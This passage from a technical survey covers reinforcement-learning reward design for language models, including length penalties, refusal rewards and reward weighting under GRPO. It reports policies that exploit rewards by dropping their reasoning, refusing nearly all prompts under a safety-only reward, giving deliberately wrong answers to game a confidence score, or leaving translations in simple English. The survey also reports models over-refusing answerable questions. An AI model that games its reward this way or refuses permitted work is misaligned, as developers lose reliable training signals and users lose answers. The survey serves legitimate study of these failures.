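That final score is 5.4 points higher than with quality-only training, with less than a quarter of the reasoning. The judge that scored the test outputs also supplied the training reward, so the policy may have learned to produce what the judge scores highly. The team describes a human audit of the judge but gives no agreement figures, and each design appears to have had only one run. The loss of reasoning under the ungated penalty is more certain than this improvement, because it was measured by a simple count and is far too large to blame on the judge or on chance.

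### Kimi k1.5 adds the penalty later

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a length penalty in a general reasoning model, built by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. During reinforcement learning, the model's responses became much longer. This improved its performance but made training and use more expensive. The Kimi team added a length reward that compares each response with the others for the same problem:

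s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives s, while a wrong one receives s if s is negative and 0 otherwise. If the responses range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a correct one receives 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 3,000 and −0.5 at 5,000. A wrong one receives 0 up to 3,000 tokens and a penalty beyond that, which reaches 0.5 at 5,000.

The team multiplies this by an unstated weight w and adds it to an accuracy reward of 1 or 0. The longest correct answer then scores 1 − 0.5w, and a wrong answer scores at most 0, so every correct answer outscores every wrong one if w is below 2. But among correct answers, the reward always favors shorter ones. Before weighting, the shortest always gets 0.5 and the longest −0.5, even if they differ by only ten tokens, whereas Alibaba's allowance doesn't penalize any reasoning that is short enough.

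In preliminary experiments, the Kimi team found that the penalty could slow early training. One possible reason is that when every response to a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so the update favors shorter attempts before the policy has learned to solve the problem. Alibaba's rule avoids this by using quality alone when no rollout qualifies.

The Kimi team's solution was to train without the length penalty first, then apply a constant penalty for the rest of training. The team calls this a gradual warm-up, but the procedure it describes has only two stages. The report does not compare training with and without the delay. A delay might not have prevented the collapse in Alibaba's experiment, which came after a promising start, because an ungated penalty introduced later could still reward the policy for dropping its reasoning.

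### A penalty that depends on requested effort

DeepSeek takes a different approach in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The prompt states an effort level from 1 to 100, and the length penalty becomes weaker as the level rises. For a response with ℓ reasoning tokens at effort b, DeepSeek adds

R_length = −min(C_max, k(b) × ℓ / L_norm)

to the reward. L_norm is a reference length, C_max caps the deduction, and k(b) falls exponentially as effort increases. Training compares responses only with others at the same effort level, so a brief low-effort response doesn't compete with a long high-effort one.

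Apart from the cap and the effort levels, the penalty is similar to the one that failed at Alibaba, since it applies to right and wrong answers alike. Yet the model kept reasoning. On AIME 2026, it used an average of 4,600 tokens at effort 25 and 11,400 at effort 100. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard competition problems, the average rose from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points over the same range of effort.

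Low effort clearly reduces accuracy on the hardest problems, although DeepSeek says users can choose an effort level to suit their budget "without sacrificing accuracy". The lowest setting in its public service corresponds to effort 50, not 25. The report includes no version trained without the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty also lowered accuracy at maximum effort.

DeepSeek's explanation of the formula helps show why one policy kept reasoning and the other stopped. The best length is the point at which one more token improves the chance of success by exactly as much as it costs. Suppose the first token adds a to that chance and the benefit of later tokens decays exponentially over a scale of s tokens. If each token costs c, the best length is

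ℓ* = s × ln(a/c)

provided that a is larger than c. With s at 20 and c at 0.01, a task where the first token adds 0.03 has a best length of 22 tokens. If the first token adds only 0.005, reasoning never pays for itself and the best length is zero.

Many shopping queries probably resemble the second case, because the next search is often obvious from the last few clicks. Applying the same length penalty to every prompt can remove reasoning from the ambiguous cases too, since the policy learns one behavior for both. Competition problems are closer to the first case. The cap may also help, because if it is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one by being shorter. DeepSeek doesn't give the values it used.

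### How far the shopping result generalizes

Alibaba's model wrote around 60 tokens of reasoning for a task with no single right answer, so its collapse is weak evidence of when, or whether, a large model solving mathematics problems would stop reasoning. But the incentive behind the collapse applies more widely. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, the average response on GSM8K shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

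On those test figures, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because shorter responses reduced the penalty by more than the lost answers reduced the reward. The penalty was so steep that a correct answer of 200 tokens earned nothing overall, and the researchers were arguing for a different way to compress reasoning. *Step-GRPO* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from about 0.82 to 0.74 as responses shortened under a fixed penalty on longer reasoning. Neither model stopped reasoning entirely, so in mathematics a gradual loss of useful steps may be more common than a complete stop.

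Reasoning can also disappear without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, apparently because short guesses earned enough reward. Alibaba's quality-only run is therefore an important control. It kept reasoning in 97.0% of outputs, which suggests that the length penalty caused the collapse.

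Training without a length penalty can leave many outputs unfinished. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to reason about decisions and penalized reasoning beyond a set budget. A 512-token budget roughly halved the length of the reasoning but reduced accuracy on one test to 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a penalty. About a third of the outputs hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing when there was no penalty, compared with about a tenth with a 3,072-token budget.

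## Refusal rewards, and models that refuse too much or too little

A policy can avoid a penalty for bad answers by not answering, just as it can avoid a length penalty by not reasoning. Not answering is sometimes the right choice. Developers want a model to decline unsafe requests and to admit when it can't answer a question, either because the question lacks necessary information or because the model lacks the knowledge or skill. In both cases, a model can refuse too little or too much. It may help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and it may make up an answer or say "I don't know" to a question it could have solved. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends measuring safety refusals separately from failures of ability.

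### A safety reward that any refusal satisfies

Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers that label a response safe, controversial or unsafe and also detect refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares two rewards that use one of these classifiers to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without a chain of thought. The first reward depends only on safety. The second also uses a helpfulness score from the reward model WorldPM, and lowers that score for unsafe responses and refusals.

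| Response | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe chain of thought or answer | 0 | Helpfulness score, but at most −10 |
| Safe refusal | 1 | Helpfulness score, but at most −5 |
| Any other safe response | 1 | Helpfulness score |

Under the safety-only reward, a refusal earns the maximum of 1 on every prompt because it contains nothing harmful. A fuller response that the classifier would label safe with probability v earns v on average. Refusing avoids the risk of an unsafe label, much as a coding agent can avoid a penalty for bad edits by asking the user questions instead.

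The team trained only on harmful prompts, from the WildJailbreak collection. Adding harmless prompts would not have closed the loophole by itself, because refusing a harmless request would still have earned a reward of 1, the same as a good answer.

The table shows the results with chain of thought enabled. Two models other than the training classifier, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, rated safety, so the policy could not score well merely by exploiting that classifier's errors.

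| Measure | Before training | Safety-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, according to Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Safe responses, according to WildGuard | 59.0% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Refusals | 6.5% | 95.2% | 6.2% |
| Win rate on general requests (Arena-Hard) | 13.7% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.6% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 48.4% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
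| GPQA | 55.9% | 53.1% | 51.2% |

The safety test has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the safety-only model refused about 2,104 prompts, so it must have refused at least 104 harmless ones even if it refused every harmful one. With the chain of thought switched off, its refusal rate was 96.6%, which implies that it refused at least 135 harmless prompts. But the model's mathematics score barely changed and its win rate on general requests fell by only two points, so its tendency to refuse seems to have been mostly limited to prompts like those it was trained on.

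The hybrid reward brought refusals back down to 6.2%. Because most of the test prompts are harmful, the model must have learned to respond to many of them without refusing or giving harmful help. Such responses are harder to judge than refusals. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on the safety-only model but differed by 14 points on the hybrid one.

The hybrid reward also penalizes justified refusals. Suppose a refusal receives −5, while a fuller response receives 0 if the classifier accepts it and −10 if it doesn't. The fuller response has a higher average reward whenever its chance of being unsafe is below one half. The reward can therefore encourage the model to take a high risk of answering a harmful prompt unsafely, which may be one reason Qwen3-235B rated the hybrid model as less safe.

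The hybrid model refused less often but lost 2.1 points on AIME 2025 and 4.7 on GPQA. The AIME loss is less than one problem out of 30, but the GPQA loss is harder to dismiss. The team does not separate refusals of harmful prompts from refusals of harmless ones, so the hybrid model's rate of wrong refusals is unknown.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) avoids both excessive and insufficient refusal by sorting the training prompts first. It rewards responses to harmful prompts for safety, and responses to harmless or ambiguous prompts for completing the task. A refusal therefore scores poorly on a harmless prompt but carries no special penalty on a harmful one. The paper reports that this split balanced safety and refusal better than a single preference reward for every prompt. The method depends on sorting the prompts correctly, which is hardest for the ambiguous ones.

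### The chance of being right at which refusing pays

For questions that a model may not be able to answer, a little algebra shows when a reward favors refusing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns a and a wrong answer earns −c. If the policy has a probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Refusing pays better when a is larger than this, which means

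p < (a + c) / (1 + c)

| Reward for refusing, a | Penalty for a wrong answer, c | Calculation | Refusing pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0/1 | 0, so never |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3/1 | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |

The first row is the ordinary accuracy reward. A guess with a 1% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01 and a refusal gets 0, so the policy maximizes its reward by always guessing.

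One of the other two rows rewards refusals and the other punishes mistakes, but under GRPO only the break-even point matters, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. A refusal reward of 0.3 with no penalty for mistakes gives the same advantages as a penalty of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, with no refusal reward. When a is 0, the break-even point is c/(1 + c), which *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

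Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used GRPO to train two small models on medical exam questions with four options, plus a fifth for "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for refusing varied from run to run.

| Reward for refusing | Break-even point | Granite 2B, correct | Granite 2B, refused | Qwen 4B, correct | Qwen 4B, refused |
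|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at the lowest setting refusing never beats guessing, and neither model refused. Granite's sudden change also fits the formula. Before training, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly without the option to refuse. If it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, every answer would have about that chance of being right, and refusing everything would score higher than answering once the break-even point passed 46.8%. Qwen's starting accuracy was 67.5%, above all four break-even points, and it never came close to refusing everything. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

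Training with the highest refusal reward cut Qwen's wrong answers to 10.3%, from 27.3% for the untrained model when it was also allowed to refuse. Correct answers fell from 65.4% to 48.0%. Qwen therefore lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided, which may be worthwhile in medicine but not in a quiz.

The trade-off can be much better. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions, with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and either −1 or 0 for a refusal. The results are averages over four benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents.

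| Reward for refusing | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| 0 | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| −1 | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| 0 | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the neutral reward for refusing lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. If both models had the same knowledge, the one that refused would have answered only about 12% of its refused questions correctly, or about 21% with documents. Both figures are well below the break-even point of 50%, so these refusals were mostly well placed, although some probably replaced correct answers.

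### Training on problems that have no answer

Another way to reward refusal is to include training questions for which refusing is correct. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, first measured what happens without such questions. They trained four models with PPO on competition mathematics, using an accuracy reward, and told the models in every prompt to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All four refused fewer unanswerable questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems to refusing 8%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites a broader test on 20 datasets, in which reasoning training reduced appropriate refusals by an average of 24%, though the test covered only two pairs of models.

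Shi and colleagues then had OpenAI's o3-mini turn ordinary problems into unanswerable ones, usually by removing or blurring a fact. In one example, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers starting at 1, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. If the words "starting at 1" are deleted, many lists fit. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The model earned a reward of 1 only if it refused an unanswerable problem or answered one of the others correctly.

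The table compares accuracy-only training with this mixture. The last column averages their rounded scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Refused, unanswerable mathematics | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% to 73% | 1% to 94% | 52.8% to 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% to 90% | 9% to 99% | 53.4% to 49.8% |
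| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% to 75% | 1% to 70% | 33.8% to 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% to 1% | 16% to 35% | 49.4% to 47.2% |

The three larger models learned to refuse, but their average accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points. Both Qwen 7B models kept their scores on MATH-500 but lost 7 or 8 points on AMC 2023. Shi and colleagues report accuracy on the answerable problems but not the share that each model wrongly refused, so some of the loss could come from weaker problem-solving rather than unnecessary refusals.

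The share of unanswerable problems acts like a refusal reward. Suppose that a fraction u of the problems have no answer, that the policy can't tell which, and that it solves the others with probability s. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)s, so refusing pays when

s < u / (1 − u)

When 10% of problems are unanswerable, a policy that can't recognize them gets more reward by refusing any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time. This threshold rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable and to 100% when half are, so at that point the policy does best by refusing everything. Real policies can recognize some unanswerable problems, which weakens the effect. Even so, when half the problems were unanswerable, accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 36% to 25% for Llama. Making only 1% of the problems unanswerable did little to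 restore refusals.

Errors in the training set have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues checked 300 samples by hand and found that o3-mini had altered about 87% of them correctly. Presumably, some of the rest still had answers and others had obvious flaws. If a problem still had an answer, the reward penalized the policy for finding it.

They conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics also taught them to refuse unanswerable factual questions. The test doesn't establish this, because all five answerable benchmarks were in mathematics, leaving no answerable factual questions for comparison. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%, above the 99% they report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

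### Wrong refusals when the evidence is there

In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) counted wrong refusals directly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with PPO to answer questions from documents in the prompt. Some prompts contained the evidence, some mixed it with irrelevant documents, and some contained only irrelevant documents. For prompts without evidence, the correct output was a fixed code meaning "no result".

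Their correctness reward is +x for a correct output and −x for an incorrect one, with x rising from 3 to 7 during training. They add ±1 for format and a weighted score for general quality. They also add a relevance reward, which is a ranking model's score for how relevant the policy's reasoning is to the question, minus the score of the most relevant document. They trained the model with and without this reward and averaged the results over four datasets.

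| Measure | Untrained | Without the relevance reward | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals when there is no evidence | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong refusals, evidence only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Wrong refusals, evidence and irrelevant documents | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy, evidence only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, evidence and irrelevant documents | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |

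Without the relevance reward, the model refused almost every unanswerable question, but also more than a third of the answerable ones. The relevance reward reduced wrong refusals but also slightly reduced correct ones, possibly because a bare refusal contains little that is relevant to the question and so earns less of this reward whether or not it is justified.

Accuracy rose even though wrong refusals nearly tripled, so the trained model must have answered the remaining questions much better. Part of that gain may come from better formatting, since Rajapakse and de Rijke counted an answer as correct only if it appeared inside the required tags.

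Wrong refusals increased mostly on datasets the model had not trained on. On its training dataset, when the prompt contained only the evidence, they rose from 7.5% to 8.8% with the relevance reward. On StrategyQA, whose questions require steps that the documents don't spell out, they rose from 9.2% to 54.6%.

One of the StrategyQA figures is suspect. With irrelevant documents added, the model trained with the relevance reward reportedly refused 85.6% of the questions and answered 34.5% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. Without StrategyQA, average wrong refusals rose from 10.2% to 19.4% with evidence only, and from 16.9% to 19.8% with irrelevant documents added. These increases are much smaller than those in the full averages, but wrong refusals still nearly doubled when the model saw only relevant evidence.

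### When the policy almost never samples a refusal

A refusal reward, like a penalty for loops, can change the policy only if some rollouts trigger it. When Jha and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to open-ended mathematics, only 0.03% of the untrained Granite model's outputs contained "I don't know". With eight rollouts per prompt, about one group in 400 would contain a refusal. Reinforcement learning with a refusal reward of −0.25 raised accuracy from 46.0% to 66.0% but left refusals at zero.

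They first fine-tuned the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers, then trained it with a refusal reward of −0.5. The model refused 39% of the problems, and its wrong answers fell to 26%. But it solved only 35% of all the problems, compared with 66% for the model that never refused. It was right on only about 57% of the problems it answered, which suggests that replacing answers at random had taught it to refuse regardless of whether it could solve the problem.

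In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead create refusals during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models on number puzzles, where the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target such as 151. Whenever a rollout ends in a wrong answer, their method adds a copy to the group that keeps the reasoning but replaces the answer with an apology and a summary of what the model tried. The original gets a reward of −1, the refusal 0, and any correct rollout 1.

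Suppose all 16 rollouts for a puzzle are wrong. The policy would ordinarily learn nothing from them, but with 16 added refusals, each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If 12 rollouts are correct and four are wrong, the method adds only four refusals. The group's mean reward is then 0.4, and each refusal has an advantage of −0.5. The policy therefore learns to refuse puzzles it solves less than half the time and to attempt those it solves more often, as the formula predicts for a = 0 and c = 1.

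| Training | 8B, correct | 8B, refused | 14B, correct | 14B, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 13.9% | 63.3% | 7.9% |
| −1 for refusing | 64.1% | 0.3% | 56.4% | 2.2% |
| 0 for refusing | 62.7% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 24.6% |
| 0 for refusing, with added refusals | 61.0% | 37.2% | 67.3% | 32.5% |

On the 8B model, a neutral reward for refusing had almost no effect by itself. Raising it to 0.5, which moves the break-even point to 75%, left the refusal rate at 0.6%. Adding the converted refusals raised the rate to 37.2%, and the model answered fewer than 2% of the puzzles incorrectly. Accuracy was 3.1 points lower than with the ordinary accuracy reward.

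According to Guan and colleagues, the reward alone failed because the model lacked refusals to learn from. In their initial analysis, untrained models never refused unless the prompt encouraged it, but in their main results the untrained 8B model refused 13.9% of the time. If it refused that often during training, about 91% of groups of 16 responses would have contained a refusal, and scarcity could not explain the failure. The policy may instead have refused at first mainly on puzzles it could solve, where refusals scored lower than correct answers, and so learned to stop refusing in general. The 14B model started with fewer refusals but learned to refuse from the reward alone, which also suggests that scarcity is only part of the explanation. Jha and colleagues' mathematics experiment is the clearer example of a policy that had almost no refusals to reinforce.

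The 8B model trained with added refusals kept most of its accuracy on other tasks, dropping from 75.4% to 74.6% on AIME 2024 and from 59.9% to 58.3% on GPQA. Guan and colleagues also report a reliability score that counts each refusal as half a correct answer, which implies that the model refused about 8% of AIME questions and 19% of GPQA questions. Most of those refusals probably replaced wrong answers, since accuracy fell so little. The 14B model lost more accuracy on Sudoku, which it had not trained on, dropping from 50.8% to 44.9%.

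Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals did far worse on the unfamiliar task. It worked reasonably well on the number puzzles, but both models refused more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

### When refusals spread to questions the model can answer

The break-even formula treats each question separately, but a policy uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes it refuse a hard question can also make it refuse an easy one. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows this on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that earned 0 for refusing. When the penalty for wrong answers was small, the model kept answering most of the problems it should have refused according to the formula. It began to refuse at a higher penalty, and at four times that level it refused even problems it had always solved before training.

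GRPO can distort the break-even point further. If a group of eight responses has seven refusals and one wrong answer, GRPO's normalization gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty was 0.1 or 9. If the one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65. As Che and colleagues point out, once answers are this rare, the size of the penalty no longer matters and the break-even point becomes 50%. A developer who set a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only when at least 90% sure would instead be training it to answer when it was 51% sure.

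The same normalization also pushes the model harder towards refusing difficult questions. If every answer in a group is wrong, any refusal in that group receives a positive advantage, however small the difference in reward. *KARL* (2026) finds that these groups have the most influence on how a policy learns to refuse, and describes a resulting "abstention collapse" under rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Wei and colleagues used the same rewards and their model still answered about half the questions, so a collapse is not inevitable.

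Che and colleagues deliberately produced a severe case of over-refusal. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions, with enough hard ones in the mixture that answering everything lost points on average. The model's first token decided whether it would answer or refuse. They then tested it on 500 questions that it could answer correctly about 95% of the time when forced to. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of these questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones. They did not use GRPO's normalization in these runs, so it can't be the cause.

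Once such a policy refuses nearly everything, it samples too few answers to learn that answering would increase its reward. The penalty for drifting from the original model also barely pulls it back toward that model. Che and colleagues trained a 7B model in the same way, and it began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues recommend removing refusal from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence r between 0 and 1, and developers decide later how much confidence an answer needs before a user sees it. The confidence report earns

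1 − (Y − r)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a chance p of being right earns the most on average by reporting r = p.

This reward also has a loophole. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1. Che and colleagues close the loophole by adding a larger reward for correctness. With 2 points for a correct answer, an attempt with accurate confidence earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate mistake still earns 1. Trained this way on the same mixture, the 1.5B model answered about 80% of the questions at the chosen threshold, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment did not test whether the model could state its confidence in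 words.

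## How much each reward should weigh in Magistral and GDPO

Mistral published almost the complete reward for its first reasoning models in *Magistral* (2025). A correct answer earns 0.9, while format, length and language are worth 0.1 each. How much each reward affects training also depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. Under standard GRPO, a bonus of 0.1 can affect an update as much as correctness does, even though correctness is worth nine times as much.

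### The whole reward in Magistral

Mistral checks the format first. An output must begin with the opening thinking tag and contain exactly one pair of tags. A mathematics answer must then appear in a box, and a programming answer must include a marked code block. An output that breaks any of these rules scores 0, and Mistral doesn't grade it further. An output that follows them earns 0.1 and goes on to three more checks.

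A correct answer adds 0.9. A programming answer is correct if it passes all the tests, usually 20. A length penalty applies only near the maximum length, growing steadily from 0 to 0.1 to signal to the policy that the cutoff is close. A language bonus adds 0.1 if, after formulas and code are removed, a classifier assigns the problem, the chain of thought and the answer to the same language.

The table scores four possible outputs for a problem in French.

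| Output | Format | Correctness | Length | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed, in French | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, boxed, reasoning in English, halfway through the penalized stretch | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, boxed, in French | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Correct, no box, in French | 0 | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 0 |

In Magistral, among outputs with a valid format, a correct answer scores at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.2. Because of the format gate, however, a correct answer without a box scores below a wrong answer with one. DeepSeek-R1's language reward has no coefficient, so a correct answer isn't guaranteed to outscore a wrong one even when both have a valid format.

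The language bonus is also coarser than DeepSeek's reward, which measures the share of words in the target language. When a classifier assigns one language to a whole chain of thought, a few foreign words probably won't change the label, so the policy still gets the full bonus. This avoids penalizing a stray technical term, but gives the policy little incentive to remove occasional mixing.

### What the language bonus cost

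In Mistral's preliminary experiments without a language reward, outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. If every training problem had been in English, the policy could have earned the language reward by always writing in English, so Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. Mistral reports that the translations and the reward were enough to make the model follow the user's language while maintaining its performance on reasoning tasks, and that the model could also reason in other languages.

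The larger model, Magistral Medium, scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 in English, up from 26.8% before reinforcement learning. Mistral also translated the test and reports that the model always reasoned and answered in the language of the question.

| Language of the test | AIME 2024 | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 69.3% | −4.3 |
| French | 68.5% | −5.1 |
| German | 66.8% | −6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7% | −6.9 |
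| Russian | 65.0% | −8.6 |
| Chinese | 63.7% | −9.9 |

These gaps amount to between one and three of the 30 problems. Mistral suggests that constraining the language of reasoning may have caused them, but adds that the model it started from showed a similar drop. The scores show that a model trained with the bonus can reason well in six other languages, but Mistral reports no run without the bonus, so we can't tell whether it lowered accuracy.

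In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for much smaller models. They trained three models with an accuracy reward alone, then with an added language bonus of 0.1 that they credit to Magistral. They tested the models on mathematics questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Accuracy without the bonus | Accuracy with it | Reasoning in the user's language with it |
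|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 41.9% | 32.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1% | 36.7% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% | 55.6% | 99.9% |

Without the bonus, the models reasoned in the user's language at most 1.3% of the time. The bonus raised that rate but lowered scores by 7 to 11 points. The drop was smaller in languages the model knew well. Qwen3-4B lost 4.2 points in French and 9.3 in Thai. Mistral's models are much larger, and most of its languages are common European ones, so a small loss is plausible for them.

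The bonus also brought back repetition. After training with it, Qwen3-1.7B got stuck repeating itself in 30.7% of its responses to AIME questions in the five languages, compared with 3.8% after training on accuracy alone. The model was reasoning in languages it had rarely reasoned in before, and nothing in this reward discouraged loops.

### When a bonus of 0.1 counts as much as correctness

Suppose eight rollouts are all correct and well formatted, but only four earn Magistral's language bonus. Those four score 1.1 and the others score 1.0. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so standard GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if the bonus were only 0.001, or if the reward were for accuracy and half the rollouts were right and half wrong.

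Now suppose four rollouts are correct, four are wrong, and two of each earn the bonus. The scores are 1.1, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, with two rollouts at each score, and their standard deviation is about 0.45. A correct rollout has an advantage of +1.10 with the bonus and +0.88 without it. The bonus raises the advantage by 0.22, compared with 2 in the first group.

Let a be the reward for correctness and b the bonus. If a share p of the rollouts is correct, and a share q of both the correct and the wrong ones earns the bonus, then the bonus moves an advantage by

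b / √(a²p(1 − p) + b²q(1 − q))

| Share of rollouts that are correct | Effect of the 0.1 bonus when half earn it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.36 |
| 0% or 100% | 2.00 |

The bonus therefore has most influence when a problem's eight rollouts are all right or all wrong, which is not rare. A policy with a 90% chance of solving a problem gets all eight right 43% of the time, and one with a 10% chance gets all eight wrong equally often.

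Mistral subtracted the group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch, which contained thousands of rollouts for many prompts. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the bonus moves an advantage by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, in both of the groups above. Correctness moves it by 2.25, so it still counts nine times as much as the bonus.

Mistral compared this method with group normalization and with no normalization, and found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how quickly responses grew longer. The comparison doesn't cover how well the model kept to one language, where a change in the bonus's effective weight would be easiest to see.

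### Why the reward that varies most takes over

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a general rule for how much each reward matters under GRPO. They measure its influence by how closely the reward correlates with the advantage. For a large group and rewards that are uncorrelated with one another, this is

correlation of reward i with the advantage = σ_i / σ

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ the standard deviation of the total. In the half-correct group above, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the language bonus 0.05, which gives correlations of 0.99 and 0.11. When every rollout is correct, correctness no longer varies and the bonus has a correlation of 1. When rewards are correlated, the formula includes an extra term, so a reward that usually rises with the others has more influence.

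Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards. BLEURT estimates how accurate a translation is, and jReadability estimates how easy Japanese text is to read. The jReadability scores varied more. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B learned to leave the sentence in simple English. The output contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability.

MO-GRPO normalizes the two rewards separately within each group before adding them, so that neither dominates because of its scale. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's translations with the untrained model's.

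| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

When translating into Chinese, the same model failed to write in Chinese in 68.7% of its outputs under GRPO and 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then tried a simpler fix, a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not recognize as Chinese. With the penalty, ordinary GRPO produced such outputs only 1.2% of the time, and the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 71.5% of cases. MO-GRPO without the penalty reached 71.7%, so the penalty worked about as well as rebalancing the rewards. But developers have to notice the loophole before they can penalize it, and MO-GRPO reduced it without that step.

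Another of their tests suggests that the scale of the rewards matters more than normalizing within each group. They measured each reward's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and used these fixed values throughout training. This also prevented the hacking, with results only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. But a reward can have a different spread on new data, which made training with fixed values unstable.

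Equal influence is also the wrong goal for most auxiliary rewards, since a developer rarely cares as much about formatting as about correctness. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest multiplying each normalized reward by a weight, but leave that for later work.

### Normalizing each reward in GDPO

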